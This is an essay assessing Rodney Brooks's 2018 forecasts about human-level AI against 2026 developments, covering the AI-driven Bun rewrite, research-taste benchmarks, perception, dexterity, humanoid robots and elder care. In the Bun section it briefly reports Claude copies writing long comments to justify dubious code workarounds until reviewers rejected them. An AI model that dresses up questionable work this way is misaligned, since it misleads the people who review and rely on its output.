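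Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once on all 1,448 files. One copy wrote the code, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and at first none of it worked. Eleven days after the start, the new version passed Bun's entire test suite, which makes more than a million checks, on all six platforms. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year, and such estimates tend to be low. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's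 *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, a rewrite that engineers expect to take nine months can take more than two years, because their colleagues keep adding features to the original.

To catch one of the faults, the reviewers had to do the kind of reading Brooks had in mind. The new code handed an object to a library to close. The library would close it slightly later, but Rust would free the object's memory at once, so the library would use memory that had already been freed and then free it again. The code compiled and looked plausible. As with the list puzzle, the reviewers had to trace step by step which piece of memory each variable referred to.

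The port introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, which is one of the problems Brooks described. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on the Rust version since its June 17 release and "barely anyone noticed".

The job was unusually well specified, because the old program defined what the new one should do and the tests could check whether it did. Sumner also designed the process and kept repairing it. Within about two minutes of the full run starting, for example, copies of Claude were interfering with each other's work. The port is therefore weak evidence about whether AI can decide what software to build. But Brooks's claim was about understanding and rewriting existing code, and it became badly wrong in less than eight years.

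In January 2026 Brooks wrote that coding assistants had evolved rapidly and no longer caused the kind of trouble he'd had with ChatGPT. "Real progress has been made in this high impact, but narrow use field," he concluded. Calling the field narrow is odd, since in 2018 he chose programming partly because it illustrated human forms of intelligence.

So Claude has rewritten software that Anthropic's programming tool depends on. This falls short of an intelligence explosion, because most of an LLM's ability lies in its weights, and tidying up code doesn't improve those. Researchers improve the weights by running experiments, so progress also depends on how well AI can choose experiments and interpret the results. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than a quarter of its AI research and development work in August 2026, but that figure doesn't show how well Claude chose experiments.

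Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured "experimental taste" on eight open-ended AI research tasks. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best attempt at each task as the baseline. They count a researcher who reaches the baseline score with half the computing power for experiments as having twice the experimental taste. They tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. Among the leading models, experimental taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 5 months. Before that it doubled every 14 months.

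TasteVal gives the models the problem to work on. When they have to come up with the research idea themselves, they fall well short of human researchers. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by LLM agents with papers that researchers in the same four areas of AI later published in 2026. The proposals often matched the papers' problems and motivations but much less often their methods, and generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap. In blind reviews, experts rated the AI proposals below the human papers, especially on their chance of success, and gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared.

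AI in late 2026 can therefore do the programming that Brooks thought self-improvement would require, and it is quickly getting better at running experiments on a given problem. It is still worse than human researchers at choosing a promising new approach.

### Reading and common sense

Brooks argued that a machine can't really read a book without common sense, the background knowledge of the world that people expect one another to have. Writers leave out whatever they assume their readers know, and even mathematical proofs skip steps. Brooks thought common sense was mainly useful for narrowing interpretations from the possible to the plausible, and then to the probable.

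He took his examples from an article by Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. They ask whether Prince William or his baby son George is taller, whether a polyester shirt would do for a salad, and whether pushing a pin into a carrot leaves the hole in the carrot or the pin. LLMs handle all of these easily. (The first needs some care by now, since George is thirteen.)

Brooks accepted in 2018 that deep learning was picking up bits of common sense, but objected that it wasn't compositional. A network might generate an image or a short film, but a person had to interpret the output to find the common sense in it. LLMs have less of this problem because they can put an inference into words and use it in the next step. In the Bun port, the reviewers' knowledge of the library's behavior was useful only because they could combine it with knowledge of when Rust frees memory.

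Brooks was also "supremely confident" that AI would need more than fifty years from 2018 to meet the requirements for an MIT degree. In 1961 a program by James Slagle, a doctoral student of Marvin Minsky, had beaten MIT undergraduates at freshman calculus, but AI did not soon pass the other courses. Brooks argued that because people design examinations for people, a student who passes one almost certainly understands the subject more generally, but a machine that passes may not.

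This is a good objection to reading too much into exam scores, but it does not apply to recent mathematics. Patel reports that an AI model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Nobody had designed the problem as a test for students, and it had no known answer for the model to memorize. It was also far harder than anything in an undergraduate mathematics course. Brooks may yet be right about the complete degree, since laboratory classes and the swimming test still require a body, but fifty years was far too long an estimate for the mathematics.

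### Planning something nobody has built

Only one of Brooks's two test systems, the services logistics planner (SLP), does not need a body. Brooks imagines a hospital asking it to design a dialysis ward in a given space. The SLP has to choose the layout, machines, staffing and opening hours. It must also consider things the hospital never mentioned, such as how cleaners will get around, how bored relatives will be in the waiting room, and what happens to patients when bad weather delays several of them at once. It then has to explain its decisions to insurers and resist cuts that would do real damage.

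Brooks adds that this must be the first dialysis ward ever, because he expected deep learning enthusiasts to reply that a network could study thousands of existing wards. A reader objected in the comments that people often do such things badly at first and improve them later, so a system that got everything right at the first attempt would already be superintelligent. The reader has a point, because Brooks says that the details must be "incredibly correct" but also that he is asking for human-level ability, and most first designs by people would fail.

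The mathematical result shows that AI can now do some things for which it has no examples to copy, and the Bun port shows that it can contribute to very long projects. METR estimated that the Mythos preview could handle about three hours of a skilled person's work, yet Sumner used a model of the same class for work he thought would take three people a year. He could do this because he divided the work into small pieces and used reviews and tests to catch the many failures.

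A hospital design is harder to check than a proof or a computer program, because nobody may notice that the corridors are in the wrong place until patients are using them. An SLP would therefore have to rely on simulation, and Brooks wanted it to build its own simulations of how groups of people would move through the ward. He thought this was closer to being achieved than the other six items on his list, because video games already did something similar, but that it still needed years of work.

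Current LLMs could draft much of such a plan, and their training data covers a great deal about waiting rooms and insurers. It is less clear whether a hospital could trust the plan. Brooks didn't want a benchmark to settle that, because he expected people to game any competition, and he was content to leave the choice of the best planners to the market. His argument from missing training examples has become much weaker since 2018, but it is still hard to check a plan before anyone builds it.

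### Understanding people

Two of the four goals in Part IV concern other people, and one of these is the language understanding of a four-year-old. Brooks notes that four-year-olds can follow a conversation for many minutes, complete other people's unfinished sentences in their heads, discuss hypothetical situations, talk nonsense and tell lies. LLMs do all of this in writing, usually in much more complicated sentences. But Brooks's four-year-old can also join a conversation among several people, working out from glances and tone of voice whom each remark is for and when somebody is about to stop talking. Fluent writing isn't evidence of that ability, which also depends on seeing and hearing.

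The other goal is the social understanding of an eight-year-old, who knows that people have different beliefs, desires and intentions. Psychologists test part of this with the false-belief task. A child and another person see a toy elephant in box A. The other person leaves the room, and the experimenter moves the elephant to box B while the child watches. The experimenter then asks the child where the other person will look for it when they return. Younger children tend to say box B, where the elephant is. Older ones say box A, because they can keep track of another person's belief even when they know it is false.

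LLMs can solve the standard false-belief task, but they have learned from many descriptions of it, so a correct answer is weak evidence that they would keep track of people's beliefs in an unfamiliar situation. Brooks also wanted something broader. His eldercare worker (ECW) has to know who in a family has heard which news, and might quietly warn a daughter at the door that her father is in a bad mood. The robot would have to notice for itself what everyone has seen, whereas a child taking the false-belief task is told.

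Brooks called the last item on his list of seven, bonding with people, "really speculative". His evidence was Kismet, a robot head that his student Cynthia Breazeal built for the doctorate she defended in 2000. Kismet detected tone of voice but understood no words and spoke only nonsense syllables. It made eye contact, followed movement and changed its expression. One volunteer who didn't know how it worked still had something like a conversation with it. He adjusted his pauses to Kismet's timing and showed it his watch, and when it drew back he asked whether he was too close.

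People mistook the robot Kismet's performance for competence, and that was enough to hold their attention. Brooks compares Kismet with dogs. A 2015 study found that when a dog and its owner look into each other's eyes, the hormone oxytocin rises in both, which leads to more eye contact. Brooks was sure that no such rise happened in Kismet. He also speculated that people and dogs may bond partly by exchanging bacteria, in which case robots might never bond with people as well as dogs do.

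For this item, Brooks asked whether people and robots could have "true empathy for each other". Chatbots have since made the human side of that look less difficult. Unlike Kismet, they understand words, and many people have become attached to them even though they have no eyes to look into. But a person's attachment to a machine doesn't show whether the machine feels anything in return.

### Memory and an ongoing existence

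Brooks complained in 2018 that AI systems ran only when somebody wanted something from them, and he still considers this a large gap. When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, somebody remarked that Lee was supported by a cup of coffee and AlphaGo by 200 engineers. The engineers found processors for it, entered the moves, placed its stones on the board and rebooted it when necessary. Brooks called AlphaGo "a super basket case". He wanted programs that look after their own needs and have what he calls an ongoing existence, in which no day simply repeats another.

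Brooks had expected one part of this much sooner. In 2018 he predicted a laboratory demonstration, no earlier than 2023, of a conversational agent that keeps long-term context and doesn't fall into obvious patterns, with products in 2025. LLMs avoid the obvious patterns, but in 2026 Brooks decided he had been too optimistic about long-term context, since an LLM's working memory is a buffer of recent text. He thinks long-term context will need episodic memory, a record of particular events the system can return to, and probably continual learning, in which the model's weights keep changing while it is in use. He saw work on both but thought it had some way to go. He doesn't expect an AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse before 2030, or a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

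It's unclear whether this will take a new method. In November, Brooks (2026) granted in *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* that neural networks and reinforcement learning were having "tremendous success after success", but warned that their progress might stall, as steam power's did around 1900 after it had transformed the world for two centuries. He doesn't claim to know when. The warning would apply to any successful technology, so it is a reason to work on alternatives but not evidence that present methods will fail at memory.

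Written notes can partly replace memory. During the Bun port, the copies of Claude shared the porting guide and a table recording how long each piece of data should last, so a new copy could follow decisions made without it. Sumner also had to write new instructions as problems appeared. When Claude kept writing long comments to excuse dubious workarounds, he told the reviewers to reject them, and the habit stopped within a few hours. The machine running the port ran out of disk space and crashed several times. Brooks had mocked AlphaGo for needing 200 people to support it. Claude still needed a person to look after it, but one engineer now did most of that work.

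## Physical work: seeing, handling and caring for people

Brooks's eldercare worker (ECW) is a robot that shares a house for ten or twenty years with an old man named Rodney. In Part II, Brooks follows the pair as Rodney declines, and almost everything the robot has to do would be routine for a human carer.

The robot must know who is in the house, and whether the person at the door is family, a regular visitor or somebody it should keep out. It will often have to do this without a clear view of a face. If someone walks into a crowded room and a person in similar clothes soon walks out, it should guess that they are the same person. When Rodney begins to forget nouns and asks for "the red thing over there", the robot has to work out what he means. Later it helps him out of bed and in the bathroom. By then he is frail and unsteady and may not be quite rational, and the robot has a split second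 to choose a movement that won't hurt or frighten him.

In Brooks's example, Rodney's pajamas are wet one morning, and he asks the robot not to tell his children or his doctor. Brooks expects early versions to follow fixed rules in such cases and to seem inhuman. He'd want a robot of human-level intelligence to balance Rodney's privacy against his health and then explain its decision. An LLM can already write a sensible discussion of this dilemma, but it's harder to build a robot that notices the wet pajamas while holding Rodney up.

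Brooks wanted the market, not a formal test, to pick out the best ECWs, as he did with the planner. In Part IV, he recalls that "pretty dumb" chatbots ended up winning Turing test tournaments. He thought a working ECW could have real economic value, unlike a chatbot that can only game such a contest. Judging ECWs this way is slow because the job lasts ten years or more, so even a perfect ECW delivered today could not complete ten years of service until the end of 2036. Contests have also helped robotics. Brooks acknowledges that one run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, led directly to the current work on self-driving cars.

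### Seeing

Finding a red object depends on color constancy. The light that reaches the eye from a surface is roughly L = I × R, where I is the light falling on the surface and R is the fraction the surface reflects. A camera measures only L, but people want to know R because it is a property of the object.

In Part III, Brooks illustrates this with a checkerboard picture by Ted Adelson of MIT, in which a green cylinder casts a shadow across some of the squares. Suppose a dark square in full light has illumination I = 1 and reflectance R = 0.3, and a pale square in the shadow has I = 0.5 and R = 0.6. Both send I × R = 0.3 to the eye, so they are the same gray in the image. People still see one as black and the other as white because the brain detects the shadow and corrects for it. The same applies separately to red, green and blue light, so a red object in odd light may not appear red in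 a camera image.

Brooks thought deep learning lacked this ability. As evidence, he cited a vision system for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with a few strips of black and white tape on it for a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign. He asked how any system could confuse the two when only one of them is red. The tape was carefully placed, so we can infer little from the example about how often the system misread ordinary signs. But it suggests that the network relied on different features from the ones people use.

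Brooks was too sure that networks would not learn color constancy on their own. The training pictures had no labels for the true colors of small patches, and he thought the computation was too complex for a network to learn by chance. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he acknowledges that image labeling improved radically once researchers stopped designing separate methods for handling boundaries, shading and color constancy. Current models that accept both pictures and text can usually find the red object in a photograph, even in poor light.

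The first of Brooks's four goals is the object recognition of a two-year-old, who knows that an oddly shaped thing with the wrong number of legs is a chair, and that a rock can serve as one. At a public talk, Brooks once invited a small girl on stage and showed her a key she had never seen, and she told him it was a key. Current models can generally do this with photographs. Brooks also wanted learning from a single example, as when a child who has seen one drawing of a giraffe recognizes a real one. This is hard to test in a model whose training data contains many examples of giraffes.

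Interpreting a scene in a home is also harder than interpreting a photograph, because the robot moves and objects are partly hidden. Still, vision has improved more than any other physical ability on Brooks's list, and driverless taxis now interpret busy streets all day with occasional remote help.

### Handling

When Brooks arrived at Stanford in 1977, robot hands had two parallel fingers that slid together and apart. Forty years later, his company was selling a hand with the same basic mechanism. In online-order warehouses, robots could bring shelves to one spot, but a person still had to pick and pack each item. Robots had made very little progress in handling anything floppy, such as cloth, meat or a person being put to bed.

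Brooks's goal here was the dexterity of a six-year-old. A child that age can usually judge, before touching an unfamiliar object, whether handling it will take one hand, two hands, or both arms and the stomach, and shapes the hand while reaching for it. Six-year-olds can also tie shoelaces, use chopsticks, dress themselves and pick up cats safely. The ECW would need all these skills and the strength to lift an adult.

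By January 2026, Brooks saw clear progress in only one kind of gripper, the suction cup, which had become much better than jointed fingers at picking things from a jumbled pile. The cup bends to fit the object, and packaging companies choose plastics that suit it. This solves part of the problem of picking items in warehouses. Brooks still expects dexterous robot hands to become generally available no earlier than 2030, and hopes for them by 2040.

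### Repairs, furniture and maps

Brooks wanted the ECW to notice when something in the house had gone wrong, such as a toilet that won't flush or a power failure, and to know whom to call. In 2018 he knew of no robot that would realize the roof had blown off. Much of this is reasoning rather than physical handling, and an LLM can do that part from a description or a photograph.

He also discussed a robot that had assembled a piece of IKEA furniture. Graduate students had spent months preparing the robot and had unpacked the parts themselves. In an unfamiliar house, Brooks wrote, a robot would have to notice the delivery, get the boxes up any steps, and open them without damaging the contents. It would then have to find, page through and understand the instructions, lay out the parts in a useful order, fetch the right tools, and hold two or three pieces together while joining them. No robot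 could do any of these things in such a house.

The steps that looked most intellectual, reading the instructions and planning the order of work, are now the easiest, because an LLM can do them. Robots have also begun to do some of the handling. *Gemini Robotics 2*, Google DeepMind's page for a model released in July 2026, claims that the model can complete tasks it has not trained on, and gives screwing in a light bulb and tying knots as examples of its dexterity. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a companion model that plans tasks lasting several minutes. Most people take much longer than that to assemble a wardrobe, and one badly driven screw can ruin a panel.

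The ECW needs maps to decide where Rodney can safely walk or use a wheelchair. Brooks did not think this was very hard for traditional robotics, but he wanted robots to find their way without GPS, which attackers can fake or disable, and in places that change from day to day. He now calls the indoor navigation of Amazon's Astro and Matic's robot vacuum impressive, but neither can handle steps. He knew of no laboratory demonstration of a home robot crossing a cluttered house and handling even one step, and by August there was still none. The ECW also has to relate its map to people and predict what a particular unsteady man will do on his way to the bathroom.

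### Why Brooks doubts that humanoids will learn dexterity

Brooks's September 2025 essay is aimed at companies building humanoid robots to take over human jobs without any change to the workplace. Such robots need hands about as good as human hands. Two of the companies, Figure and Tesla, planned to train their robots mainly on video of people doing tasks.

Brooks argues that video is the wrong data for teaching robots to handle objects. Learning from examples transformed speech recognition, image labeling and language processing, but in each case engineers first prepared the input using what they knew about people. Speech systems, for instance, cut sound into frames of perhaps 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands, using methods from telephone engineering. Nobody has a comparable technology for recording, storing and playing back touch.

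People depend heavily on touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anesthetized, she takes four times as long, repeatedly failing to pick up a match and then fumbling to turn it the right way.

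He also argues that the robots are learning the wrong thing. Researchers usually train a robot to learn a policy, which maps its current sensor readings to its next action. Brooks thinks people follow a plan for the whole task and use touch to adjust it as they go. In January he said he was confident that both criticisms would hold for at least the next ten years. He was less sure of a third, that learning may be the wrong approach altogether.

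His case against video is persuasive, but it doesn't prove that robots need anything like human touch. The woman did light the match. In 2018 Brooks remarked that anyone holding a cheap plastic reach grabber is more dexterous than any robot hand ever made, and a grabber has no sense of touch at its tips. The user feels some force through the handle, but most of the skill must come from the user's eyes and brain. So better control might achieve a lot even with poor hands. When a reader suggested that robots could make up for missing touch with other sensors, Brooks replied that he had no quarrel with that, because he was objecting to the use of ordinary cameras alone.

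Another reader pointed out that skeptics had once said much the same about language, arguing that a machine could not master words without experience of the things they refer to. LLMs proved them wrong, and perhaps enough video could similarly teach robots to use their hands. But the reader also noted that the internet has a vast amount of text and no comparable record of dexterity. If Figure and Tesla have to make that record themselves, it could take a very long time.

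Brooks's remaining objection concerns the physical danger of walking humanoids. They stay upright by pumping energy into their movements when they start to tip, and if they fall anyway, their metal legs can hit anyone nearby. Small humanoids seem safe enough, but a robot's mass grows with the cube of its height if its proportions stay the same, so one twice as tall weighs eight times as much. Brooks multiplies the energy by eight as well, but for a robot toppling over the factor is sixteen, because its weight also falls twice as far.

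Brooks advises people to stay at least three meters from a full-size walking robot, which would rule out using one to lift anybody. Some manufacturers have moved to lighter robots, but those aren't strong enough to support an elderly person. A commenter from Agility Robotics, which makes the walking robot Digit, answered that factories can fence robots off for now, and that 24 months (until September 2027) was a conservative estimate for one that can safely work beside people. Brooks doubted it would happen that soon.

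Brooks knows this business well, having sold thousands of humanoid robots with arms but no legs. He also has a stake in the argument, because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots. Investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids will supposedly take most jobs within two years.

### Robots at work in 2026

In the same essay, Brooks predicted that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Scientific American contrasts this with a remark by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, who in March 2025 called the remaining gap "a few-years-away problem".

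The best evidence for Huang's side came in November 2026. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) announced Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model, a type of model that turns camera images and instructions into movement. The model was tested on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. According to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid robots picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. One model kept track of the job while another controlled the arms and hands. The robots worked autonomously and succeeded 96% of the time.

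In January, Brooks wrote that humanoids had demonstrated no practical work, and that every live demonstration of them handling objects in front of an audience relied on a remote operator. The Mercedes trial makes the first claim out of date and shows that a humanoid can do factory work without an operator.

But this was a trial, and the job was narrow. A production line presents the same kinds of part over and over, while a home robot would have to work in unfamiliar kitchens. DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long the trial lasted or whether they kept pace with the line. If the 96% refers to individual brackets, a robot that handles a thousand a day would get forty of them wrong. A factory can have someone catch those mistakes, but an error rate of one in twenty-five would be far too high for a robot lifting Rodney out of bed.

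DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 real tasks in the laboratory, including serving food with tongs, transferring liquids and tying a bow on a gift box. Tying a bow is similar to tying shoelaces, which is on Brooks's list for six-year-olds. 凤凰网 reports success rates 30 to 100% higher than those of an earlier baseline, depending on the task. These are relative gains, so a robot could double its success rate on a task and still fail often.

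None of these results comes from a home. In January, Brooks wrote that the humanoid companies' plans for customers' houses all involved a person steering the robot remotely. In August, he complained that the "homes" in their demonstrations were movie sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody living in them. Brooks co-founded iRobot, which has put 55 million cleaning robots in real homes. One reader of his dexterity essay, who lives in a two-person household, has to rescue a small wheeled robot almost every week. Even The Next Web's report on Gemini Robotics 2, *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, judged that robots were far from tidying as easily and competently as a person.

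Robots are further behind in caring for people. In 2018 Brooks predicted that before 2028 no robot would give the elderly physical help with several tasks, such as washing, using the toilet and getting in and out of bed. In August 2026 he declared this prediction safe, because nobody had shown a robot that could do even one of those tasks repeatedly. He thinks such a robot is "much, much further away". His prediction for 2028 looks sound. The Mercedes trial gives some reason to doubt that the robot is so much further away, since robot control is improving quickly, but that trial involved handling brackets, and a person being helped can lose their balance or grab at the robot for support.

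The first useful machines may not look human. Brooks suggests a specialized robot, with whatever arms and wheels it needs, that does the lifting while a human carer does the rest. With its help, one carer could look after a frail person far better than without it. Such a robot would be valuable but would not pass his test.

### Whether any of this matters for intelligence

An AI does not need hands to transform or endanger the world. The intelligence explosion requires programming and research, which are mental work, and an AI could pay people to do physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI leaves out physical work. Brooks partly concedes the point about danger. He jokes in Part II that he made sure both of his imaginary systems would have plenty of chances to kill people, and one of them is a planner with no body.

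Brooks includes hands mainly because he thinks intelligence should rest on perception and action in the world. In Part IV, he asks researchers to "ground everything" in them. The idea dates back at least to 1948, when Alan Turing proposed replacing the parts of a man with machinery, one by one, and letting the result roam the countryside to learn for itself, though he thought this too hard for the technology of the day. LLMs have badly weakened the argument because, as Brooks admits, they became fluent without any of the experience of the world that he and everyone else had expected them to need.

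Brooks also has a simpler reason for including elder care, one that LLMs don't affect. He set out to describe machines that could do people's jobs as well as people can, and caring for the old is one of those jobs. Too few people will be available to do it. In August 2026, he warned that most people now between 40 and 65 will have no care workers to look after them at the end of their lives.
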